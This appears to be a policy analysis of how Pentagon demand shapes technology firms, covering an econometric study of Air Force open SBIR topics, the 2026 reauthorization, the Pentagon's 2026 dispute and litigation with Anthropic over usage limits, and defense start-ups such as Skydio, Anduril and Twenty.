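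Suppose a topic has 14 applicants and enough money for three. The firm in third place wins and the firm in fourth place loses, though their scores may be almost the same. The two firms are otherwise alike in most respects, so if third-place firms go on to do better than fourth-place firms across hundreds of topics, the award is probably the reason. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

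The design fails if evaluators can raise a favorite's score above the cutoff. Howell and colleagues looked for signs of this and found no bunching of firms just above it. They also made 22 comparisons of firms immediately on either side, covering matters such as age, size, earlier patents and earlier contracts. Only one showed a clear difference, about what chance would produce. Evaluators often disagreed, and 81 percent of applicants had at least one score at odds with their result, as when a losing firm outscored a winner on technology, so one evaluator would have found it hard to decide the outcome alone.

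The main sample contains 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Howell and colleagues followed them until January 2023. To use all of these firms rather than only the closest pairs, they estimated an equation that in simplified form is

Y = α + β₁ × Award + β₂ × Award × Open + (rank, score and topic terms).

Y is 1 if the firm later achieved some outcome, such as a military contract, and 0 otherwise. Award is 1 for winners, and Open is 1 for open topics. β₁ is therefore the effect of winning a conventional award, and β₁ + β₂ is the effect of winning an open one. The rank terms account for higher-scoring firms possibly doing better even without an award, and the topic terms ensure that each winner is compared only with losers from the same competition. The regression gives more weight to firms near the cutoff.

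### What the awards did

For later military contracts, β₁ is −0.086 and β₂ is 0.200. Their sum is 0.114, so an open award raised a firm's chance of a contract by 11.4 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for each outcome.

| Outcome after the award decision | Share of all firms in the sample | Effect of a conventional award (points) | Effect of an open award (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
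| Pentagon contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| Any patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Patent of above-median originality | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
| Two or more SBIR awards | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

Conventional awards brought no gain in contracts, venture capital or patents. The negative figures for contracts and venture capital could be due to chance, and the one for patents is borderline. Open awards brought gains in all three. The originality result bears on the direction of research as well as its amount, because a patent counts as original if it draws on earlier inventions from a wide range of fields.

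The last row of the table is evidence of program lock-in, in which an SBIR award mainly leads to more SBIR awards. Firms that narrowly won a conventional award were more likely to win further ones than firms that narrowly lost, so the first award itself seems to have helped, beyond the firms' own merit. The estimated effect of 9.3 points is only weakly significant. A larger sample of 14,743 conventional proposals from 2003 to 2016 gives 5.7 points with much less uncertainty, so the lock-in is probably real but smaller than the main estimate suggests.

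The sizes of the open effects are also uncertain. The 20-point gap between open and conventional awards in later contracts has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 point to 39, and the Air Force had held only six open competitions by the end of the study period. An estimate using all 21,365 proposals since 2003 puts the effect of an open award on contracts at 7.4 points. In a 2023 draft of the paper, which used a different selection of firms, Howell and colleagues estimated the effect on venture capital at 6 points, half the published figure. The direction of the result was the same in nearly every version they tried, so it is more certain than any one estimate of the size.

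Even so, the awards look cheap. Each first-stage open award was $50,000 and raised a firm's chance of winning a military contract by 11.4 percentage points, so the Air Force spent about $440,000 on these awards for each additional firm that won a contract. The full cost is higher, because many winners went on to second-stage awards. In the 2023 draft, Howell and colleagues estimated that one more open competition gave the Air Force a net benefit about $700,000 greater than an equivalent conventional one.

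A $50,000 award pays for little development at a firm that can raise millions. Howell and colleagues think it matters mostly because the firm finds a part of the military that wants its product and can show investors a large potential customer. Investors may also expect a second-stage award, which averages about $830,000. This fits Belenzon and Cioaca's evidence that companies respond to the later purchases a research contract implies. About half of the winners' subsequent contracts came from outside the Air Force, which suggests that the firms had learned to sell to the Pentagon generally, not just to one office.

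Matching funds complicate the venture capital result. In all but the first two open rounds, the Air Force offered to match outside money that firms raised before the second stage, so investors had an extra reason to back the winners. Howell and colleagues still found a gain after excluding the investments that the Air Force had matched, but the rounds without matching included only 235 firms, too few to settle how much of the effect comes from openness alone.

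### Different firms or different behavior

About 20 percent of applicants to open topics were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, Boston or New York, compared with 12 percent for conventional topics. Open-topic applicants were also four times as likely to have already raised venture capital. The cutoff accounts for differences between winners and losers in the same competition, but not for these differences between the two groups of applicants. Perhaps any small award helps a Silicon Valley start-up more than it helps an established contractor. If so, the Air Force could have gotten similar results by keeping its detailed topics and advertising them to start-ups.

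Adjusting for age, size and 25 categories of technology only reduced the gap in later contracts from 20.0 points to 18.6. When Howell and colleagues split the sample at the median age and size, the advantage of open awards in winning contracts came mainly from the older and larger firms. The advantage in raising venture capital came mainly from the younger ones, so the venture capital result seems to depend on who applies.

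A more direct check uses 507 firms that had applied for conventional topics before 2018 and later applied for an open one. More than half had held Pentagon contracts. Winning an open award raised their chance of a further contract by 15 to 16 percentage points and their chance of an original patent by 9 to 11. Winning a conventional award had no measurable benefit for the same group. The difference is therefore hard to attribute to the kind of firm.

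Howell and colleagues also looked for variation in openness within the conventional program. They used software to represent the meaning of each proposal's summary as a set of numbers, then measured how much the proposals under each topic differed. Similar proposals presumably meant a narrow topic. One of the narrowest topics was on modifying a model of landing gear fatigue, and one of the broadest was on wearable devices for measuring exposure to chemicals. Open topics averaged 0.65 on this measure, and conventional ones averaged 0.21.

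They then compared the broadest third of conventional topics with the rest, using 19,494 proposals from 2003 to 2019. Firms that won a narrow topic were about 3 percentage points less likely to patent than firms that just missed out. The effect of winning was 7 points higher in broad topics, making it a small gain there. With more controls, the gap between broad and narrow topics remained, but the gain mostly disappeared. The evidence that narrow topics discourage patenting is stronger than the evidence that somewhat broader ones encourage it. A plausible reason is that a firm busy with a product only the Air Force wants, or with its next proposal, has little to patent for other customers.

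These checks may miss some selection. Howell and colleagues calculated that, on pessimistic assumptions, hidden differences between applicants could account for about half of the open program's advantage in contracts and venture capital, which would still leave a sizeable effect. The 2023 draft adds a comparison with two other Pentagon reforms from 2018, which drew similar start-ups through faster contracting and outreach but kept specific topics. The open program had larger effects than either.

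### How far the result reaches

An estimate from a cutoff strictly applies only to firms near it, and the cutoffs differed between open and conventional competitions. About half of open applicants won, so firms that barely won ranked near the middle of the applicants, while those that barely won conventional competitions ranked in roughly the top sixth. This difference could matter if the best conventional winners benefited and those near the cutoff did not. Howell and colleagues found no sign of such a benefit among the highest-scoring 15 percent of winners, though their estimates for this group are imprecise.

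A more serious reservation concerns the measure of military use, which records whether a firm later held any Pentagon contract worth at least $50,000, whatever the contract was for. It covers only contracts that firms hold directly, so a firm that sold a new aircraft coating to Lockheed Martin as a subcontractor would probably be counted as having no success. As a result, conventional topics, which often concern parts for existing equipment, may look worse than they are. Meanwhile, firms with civilian products, which the open program was meant to attract, should do well on the venture capital and patent measures. The researchers' ties to the military are also relevant, since Rathje worked for the Air Force and Howell was an unpaid adviser to the Pentagon for the research.

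The awards were small and unclassified, and nobody knows whether the same approach would work for a $200 million agreement with a frontier AI company or for a secret program. The study does not count AI firms, but there were probably few. A text classifier labeled fewer than a third of the open proposals nearest the cutoff as software, and all the awards predate the current generation of models. The open winners did include Scale AI, though, which prepares training data for AI systems, and Anduril, which later became a major contractor.

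The study's outcomes also do not separate offensive from defensive uses. Open topics may favor defense in cybersecurity, because they asked for unclassified technology with civilian customers, and offensive tools have almost no civilian customers. This is an inference from the rules, and the study has no direct evidence on how an open topic reserved for defensive tools would perform.

### Open topics after the 2025 lapse

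The Air Force's example spread quickly. Between fiscal years 2019 and 2021, federal agencies made 41 percent of their SBIR awards through open topics, worth $4.1 billion. The Pentagon's share was 31 percent. The Department of Homeland Security, which is responsible for much of the government's civilian cyber defense, made none. The Air Force planned to put 80 percent of its SBIR budget into open topics. In 2022 Congress required every part of the Pentagon with an SBIR program to run at least one open topic a year, far fewer than the Air Force was then running.

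Congress then let the whole program's authority lapse in autumn 2025. For six months agencies could not make new SBIR awards, but they could still buy products that earlier awards had produced. President Trump signed a law on April 13, 2026 that restored the program until September 30, 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Agencies that spend $100 million or more a year on outside research must again reserve 3.2 percent of that spending for SBIR.

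The law also allows "strategic breakthrough" awards of up to $30 million to firms that have already won a second-stage award. The firm must match the money with new private capital or other federal funds. At the Pentagon, a senior acquisition official must also commit to including the technology in the department's budget plans. These awards could close the gap between a working prototype and a purchase, but only for products that an official has decided to buy.

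Congress tried to deal with lock-in by capping how many proposals a firm can submit, starting in fiscal year 2027. Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, describes the caps as an attempt to deal with the purported mills. Each agency can set its limit per year, per round or per topic. According to a statement in the Congressional Record, the Pentagon gave assurances that it would set its limit per topic, and the Air Force has announced a limit of one proposal per topic. That will do little to restrain a mill, which can still send one proposal to each of sixty topics.

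In AFWERX's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Q&A* (2026), officials told firms to expect fewer open topics. AFWERX is replacing traditional open topics with "focused" ones, in which officials choose a gap in the Air Force's abilities and firms propose ways to fill it. It also plans to make larger awards, which it thinks are more likely to lead to products the Air Force uses. As of December 2026, both forthcoming rounds listed on AFWERX's *Get Funded* page were for specific topics, with first-stage awards of up to $323,000. Specific topics start from a problem defined by an Air Force user and sometimes call for products with no civilian use, according to AFWERX's *Specific Topic* page.

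The causal evidence favors the open topics that the Air Force is cutting back, although a specific topic comes with a customer, which many winners of open awards never found. Focused topics could keep some of the benefit of open ones if officials write them broadly. The Department of Energy's topics typically cover a whole field, such as solar hardware and software, and an earlier study by Howell found that its SBIR awards had strong positive effects. The first Air Force topics after the lapse, listed in AFWERX's *Post-Reauthorization Update & Path Forward* (2026), vary in breadth. One, "Runtime Assured Autonomy", leaves room for many designs, while another asks for low-cost antennas that let swarms of small drones jam signals together.

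## How the Pentagon influences AI companies that barely depend on its money

Small firms adapt to the Air Force's topics because the awards, and the purchases that may follow, matter to them. The companies that build the most capable AI models depend much less on Pentagon money. For Anthropic, the full $200 million of its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon now equals about a day's revenue. Yet within eight months of signing similar agreements, Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and from every company that supplies the armed forces.

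### Pressure that does not depend on the size of the order

A company has to meet the Pentagon's conditions before it can sell there, and some take a long time. Cloud software needs a security authorization through FedRAMP, a program for the whole federal government, and the Pentagon adds its own ratings for sensitive military data. Classified work also requires a security clearance for the company itself. Anthropic got its clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The clearance doesn't help with sales to anyone else, so a company has more to lose from a quarrel with the Pentagon once it has been vetted.

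Security standards can also spread to products the Pentagon never buys. In November 2025 the Pentagon began requiring suppliers to certify the security of networks that hold sensitive military information and to pass the requirement on to their subcontractors. A parts maker with a single office network will probably secure its civilian work too, because running two networks costs more. AI companies have less reason to apply military standards for a model's behavior to their civilian products, since they can keep a separate version for the government.

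Exclusion has wider effects than either kind of condition because it affects a company's other customers. A contractor barred from using an AI model in its military work may find it simpler to stop using the model altogether. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures against it could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If the loss were $2 billion and the company saw a one in ten chance of suffering it, the expected loss would be $200 million, the most the whole agreement could pay. A threat can therefore matter more to a company than the contract, even if the company thinks the government will probably not carry it out. Nobody could check Anthropic's revenue estimate because a judge suspended the measures within a month.

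### What the companies allowed before the dispute

AI companies publish usage policies, which list what customers may not do with their models. OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept its ban on developing weapons. OpenAI explained that the old wording might have forbidden work it was already doing with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software.

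After employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone video, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It withdrew the promise in February 2025, citing global competition over AI.

No one had publicly threatened to exclude either company, and OpenAI's change came eighteen months before the July 2025 awards and Google's five months before. Expected sales are therefore a more likely influence than fear of punishment, though both companies also had other reasons to want government work.

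Defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had a dedicated version called Claude Gov. By January 2026 the terms for military users allowed them to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

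The July 2025 agreements paid the four companies to build prototypes. The news site The Intercept later sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) quotes the agreements' stated purpose, which was to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The applications ranged from logistics to "warfighting". The prototypes became the basis of AI tools now running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Officials blacked out much of the text, so the documents show more about what the Pentagon wanted than about what the companies' engineers changed.

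### The dispute with Anthropic

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the platform that gives military staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

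Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits partly on technical grounds, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He later described that use as "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". On surveillance, he argued that AI had changed what was possible in ways that "existing law was not written to address". If so, a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans from such surveillance. The company also told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

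Pentagon officials seem to have objected less to the content of the limits than to a company setting them. Hegseth privately called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but publicly accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

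The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) made the government's case more fully. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He thought officials accountable to voters should set the terms of war. This is a strong argument against making the military phone a company for approval in the middle of an operation. It is weaker against a limit both sides know about before they sign, because the Pentagon can plan around it or buy elsewhere.

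On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He told Amodei that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defense. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

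Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies that relied on it, like the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. Trump wrote that the company had tried to force the military to "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on March 3, and days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

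The effects spread quickly to agencies with no military role. The Treasury and the housing finance regulator stopped using Claude, and one of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

Negotiations continued despite the designation. Michael had written the memorandum justifying it, warning that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". On March 4, the day after Hegseth acted on the memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

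### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin heard the challenge to his use of one of those laws, which Congress passed out of concern about attacks through the global technology supply chain. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Lin suspended the measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

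The government's argument changed during the case. Michael first stated that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic answered that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot access it, and the government did not dispute this. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a later version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it in operations, and that the government had not explained why those tests would fail to catch tampering. She concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing them, which violated the First Amendment, and that they should have given the company a chance to respond first.

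Lin also held that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business. But she left the Pentagon free to choose its AI suppliers, so it could still reject a company whose terms it disliked.

Under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, Anthropic's challenge went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused on April 8 to suspend the designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of interfering with military supply during the U.S. war with Iran.

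The same judges upheld the designation two to one on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a risk the law covers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, the two judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, had already suggested at the May hearing that an unpredictable product from a supplier the government no longer trusted could be reason enough. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

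Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws, but they disagree about how far a loss of trust can justify exclusion without evidence of sabotage. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted a rehearing because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

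As of December 2026, Anthropic has won against the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, but the narrower exclusion from Pentagon systems stands and can still affect contractors' civilian work. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that did so would give up Claude in its civilian work too, even though no official had ordered it to.

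### What the other companies accepted

Google and xAI had accepted the lawful-use clause for GenAI.mil before the dispute reached a crisis. According to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, both companies also removed some restrictions built into the models. OpenAI accepted the clause too, but offered the Pentagon the same ChatGPT the public uses, with its standard guardrails. It signed an expanded version of its 2025 agreement on February 6.

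Hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal for classified work. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* lists a ban on mass domestic surveillance among OpenAI's stated limits. The limits also covered directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI argued that its limits were easier to enforce than Anthropic's because the Pentagon could reach the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI would keep running its own safety software and its cleared staff would stay involved. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

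SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI published new wording against domestic surveillance on March 2, after a public backlash. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that the wording covered only "intentional" surveillance and called this a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, also distrusted the wording, though he co-founded a political group that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic helps fund.

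The Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that sound much like the ones it punished Anthropic for keeping. This may be because OpenAI had accepted the lawful-use clause and protected its limits mainly through the way it delivered the model, while Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would bind the Pentagon even where the law did not. Lin's explanation is that officials were punishing public criticism. Amodei wrote in a memo to staff that the administration disfavored Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump and had favored AI regulation. The published contract terms are too incomplete to decide between these explanations, and more than one may be true.

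### Contract terms and what models are trained to do

A model can still refuse a use that the contract permits. To influence which capabilities exist, the Pentagon would have to change the models as well as the contract terms, and there is much less evidence that it has changed the models.

Claude Gov is the best-documented government-only model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of its staff's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A tailored version avoids some of these refusals. Claude Gov also has weaker monitoring than the public model. Its monitoring system scores prompts for risk but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

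The Pentagon wanted something similar from OpenAI. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the signed agreement did not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. A Pentagon spokesman said that no current contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. The document is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon asked for such a model, but poor evidence that OpenAI built one.

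Officials also have access to models that Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, calls "military-tuned." Vincent does not describe the tuning, which could involve training on military documents, fewer refusals, or little more than a secure installation. One official's complaint suggests that it has not gone far. The official said that work that took four hours on government systems could be finished in 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription, and blamed the lack of agents and of connections to other software.

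Nearly all the documented changes affect which requests a model refuses rather than what it can do. Reducing refusals generally takes far less work than training a model to do something new, and a company can do it in a separate copy of the model without changing its public product. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon led any of the four companies to develop an ability that the company would not have developed otherwise. Some of the work is secret, so such cases may exist.

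In cybersecurity, the influence seems to have run from the company to the government. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program giving selected organizations access to its new Mythos model for defensive work. Anthropic had briefed officials beforehand, and it later extended access to government partners. News reports at the time described the Pentagon's National Security Agency as already deploying the model. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by June agencies were pressing for tools like Mythos, while the White House gave them no guidance. Nothing public indicates that a military order prompted Mythos. The government sought access to a capability Anthropic had already built, while defending in court its position that the company was a security risk.

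### Rival suppliers

The Pentagon ought to have a weaker hold on each of several competing suppliers, since they can all sell to a worldwide market instead. Anthropic's experience partly supports this, because its revenue kept growing after it refused the Pentagon's terms. In court, the government cited Anthropic's rising valuation as a sign that it had suffered little. Lin answered that the injunction had been protecting the company, so its growth cannot show how it would have fared under the full set of measures.

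But competition also makes each supplier easier to replace, as Hegseth reminded Amodei in February. Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Claude, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that Maven users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. Michael had an obvious interest in presenting the move as a success. Still, replacing a model that Pentagon staff and contractors had built into their systems took little more than six months.

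Michael concluded that, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon should never again depend on a single model. Having several suppliers protects it against a refusal by any one of them.

The companies might have resisted more effectively together. If all four had kept limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or use weaker models. Once three had accepted the lawful-use clause, the Pentagon only had to switch suppliers when the fourth refused. But agreeing on common terms might have broken antitrust law. Some employees of OpenAI and Google did file a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, in their personal capacities.

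A supplier's bargaining position depends on how easily a rival's model can do the same work. Several models can draft documents or summarize intelligence. Anthropic's Mythos was harder to replace when it appeared, and the company and the White House began talks about working together on it only seven weeks after the president had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

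## How start-ups changed course as military demand changed

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and keep growing because it had other customers, but few start-ups could do the same. A young company often makes a single product, so when its main customer changes, it usually has to change the product too, and outsiders can see that change.

Some start-ups have redesigned civilian products for the armed forces, and some have planned from the start to sell to them. Others gave up military work for a larger civilian market. Venture capital speeds up the shift toward military work because it lets a start-up spend far more on a military product than the Pentagon has paid for one.

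### How a small contract attracts a large investment

A first contract is often worth little in itself. Investors care about it as evidence that the Pentagon wants the product. Suppose an invented start-up will be worth $1 billion if it becomes a regular military supplier and nothing if it does not. An investor gives it a 10 percent chance, so the company is worth $100 million today. Suppose also that 60 percent of the start-ups that eventually succeed win an early contract, compared with 20 percent of those that fail. If this one wins a contract, its chance of success becomes

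(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.25.

The company is now worth $250 million. If the contract paid $5 million, it added 30 times that amount to the company's value.

The founders can then sell a fifth of the company for $50 million. They hire engineers, apply for security clearances and build the features that military testers ask for. This makes it harder to turn back, because the staff and the product now suit one customer. The investors also paid for a chance at $1 billion, so they will probably resist a return to a safer civilian business worth $80 million.

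The contract is informative only if some firms fail to get one. If the Pentagon gave a trial to every start-up that asked, the investor in the example would still put the chance at 10 percent. But the Air Force's open awards raised a firm's chance of venture investment by about 12 percentage points, so investors seem to respond even to small awards.

Investors also try to change what the Pentagon buys. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that has backed Skydio and Anduril, created a fund for government contractors in 2023. Defense One's *The Pentagon's new startup focus is pushing established companies* reports that the firm lobbied for a legal preference for commercial technology and got it into the Senate's version of the 2026 defense authorization act. Established contractors are investing in newer companies too. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that has worked for the Air Force since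 1947, tripled its planned investment in them to $300 million after Hegseth and other officials pushed for more commercial purchases. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) emphasizes industry's influence on the Pentagon, crediting Silicon Valley firms with remaking how it contracts.

### Skydio

Skydio's early drones, on sale from 2018, could follow a cyclist through trees and film the ride without a pilot. In 2019 the Army picked Skydio as one of six companies to share $11 million for prototypes of a small reconnaissance drone. Late that year Congress barred the Pentagon from buying Chinese drones, which excluded DJI, the world's largest drone manufacturer.

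In 2020 Skydio announced the X2, a sturdier drone with a thermal camera, for companies and the military. The Pentagon soon approved it for military use, and DroneLife (2023) lists Skydio among the first companies to receive this approval, known as Blue UAS. In March 2021 Skydio raised $170 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion. In February 2022 the Army awarded it a production contract worth up to $99.8 million over five years, and a year later it raised another $230 million at a valuation of $2.2 billion. Skydio stopped selling drones to consumers on August 10, 2023.

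Skydio kept its drones' core ability to fly around obstacles without a pilot when it moved to new customers, but it changed the features built on that ability. The consumer model had automatic camera moves, while Army Technology's *Skydio X10D sUAS, US* describes the current military model as designed for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

This sequence closely fits the loop, but Skydio had other reasons to leave the consumer market. FLYING's *Skydio Just Shuttered Its Consumer Drone Business* notes DJI's position there, and a small American company would have struggled against DJI's prices. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Skydio Pulls Out of Consumer Market*, Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, instead pointed to the company's more than 1,500 business and public-sector customers, including police forces. Military demand probably explains the X2 better than it explains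 the decision to drop hobbyists.

Skydio's other customers became important in November 2024, when the Army chose a rival, Red Cat, for the next phase of the same reconnaissance program. A company that sold only to the Army might not have recovered. Two years later Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, agreed to invest $1.2 billion in Skydio at a valuation of $5.2 billion before the investment. Page (2026), in *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition*, reports that Axon will be the only distributor of Skydio's drones to public safety customers in the US and Canada, while Skydio keeps control of its military business.

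### Companies founded to sell to the military

Anduril never had a civilian product to abandon. Palmer Luckey, who had sold the virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook, founded it in 2017 with several former Palantir employees. Its first important customer was Customs and Border Protection, rather than the Pentagon. In 2018 the agency tried out Anduril's sentry towers, which use cameras, radar and AI to spot people and vehicles, and in July 2020 it announced plans for 200 of them. That month Anduril raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.9 billion.

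Anduril then adapted the software behind the towers to detect and intercept drones. In January 2022 Special Operations Command, which runs the military's commando units, gave it a counter-drone contract worth up to $968 million over ten years. The company's valuation rose from $4.6 billion in June 2021 to about $8.5 billion in December 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine a month after the award and investors became keener on arms makers generally, so the contract may not explain the rise on its own. By June 2025 the valuation was $30.5 billion. Foreign sales have grown too, and Williams (2026), in *Defense Business Brief*, reported Anduril's first NATO contract in July 2026.

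The founders had decided to sell to the government before any agency placed an order. Military demand is reflected in the sequence of their products, which went from border surveillance towers to weapons that bring down drones and, later, an uncrewed fighter aircraft for the Air Force.

Twenty depends more heavily on military demand, because its product has almost no lawful private market. Former military hackers and security specialists founded the company in the fall of 2024 to help the armed forces automate cyber operations against foreign networks. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025), they were betting that the Pentagon would shift from defense to offense. In the summer of 2025, Twenty signed contracts worth up to $12.6 million. Griffin (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is spending millions of dollars on AI Hackers*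 that this sum came from Cyber Command and that Twenty also has a $240,000 research contract with the Navy.

Twenty then raised $38 million in venture funding in 2025, $100 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $1 billion, and $30 million more in July at $1.2 billion. The total of $168 million is about 13 times the maximum value of its largest published award, though its secret contracts may well be bigger. One early backer was In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit venture fund that invests on behalf of the CIA and other agencies, so the government showed interest as an investor as well as a customer. *Cyber Warfare Startup Twenty Raises $100M in Series B Funding Round* (Edwards, 2026) lists another early backer, Tim Junio. His company Expanse sold to the security firm Palo Alto Networks for $1.25 billion, so some of the profit from protecting networks has evidently gone into offensive cyber work.

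Joseph Lin, Twenty's chief executive, told Axios' *Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion* (2026) that the June money would speed up research and the "existing roadmap that we have". If so, the investment changed the pace and scale of Twenty's work, but the founders' expectations about the Pentagon had already set its direction. Twenty's *America's First VC-Backed Cyber Warfare Startup Raises Additional $30M from Khosla Ventures* (2026) cites "unprecedented government demand" for offensive tools. A company raising money has an incentive to describe demand that way, though the contracts and In-Q-Tel's involvement give the claim some support.

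Smack Technologies, founded by former Marine special operators, builds military planning software, which the large AI companies have not made a priority. A commander might need aircraft, sensors and munitions from several continents to arrive in an exact order, seconds apart. Co-founder Andrew Markoff argued in Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* that general chatbots cannot do the time and distance calculations this requires. Smack combines many small models, trained for particular tasks, with older planning algorithms, and runs them on local computers when communications fail.

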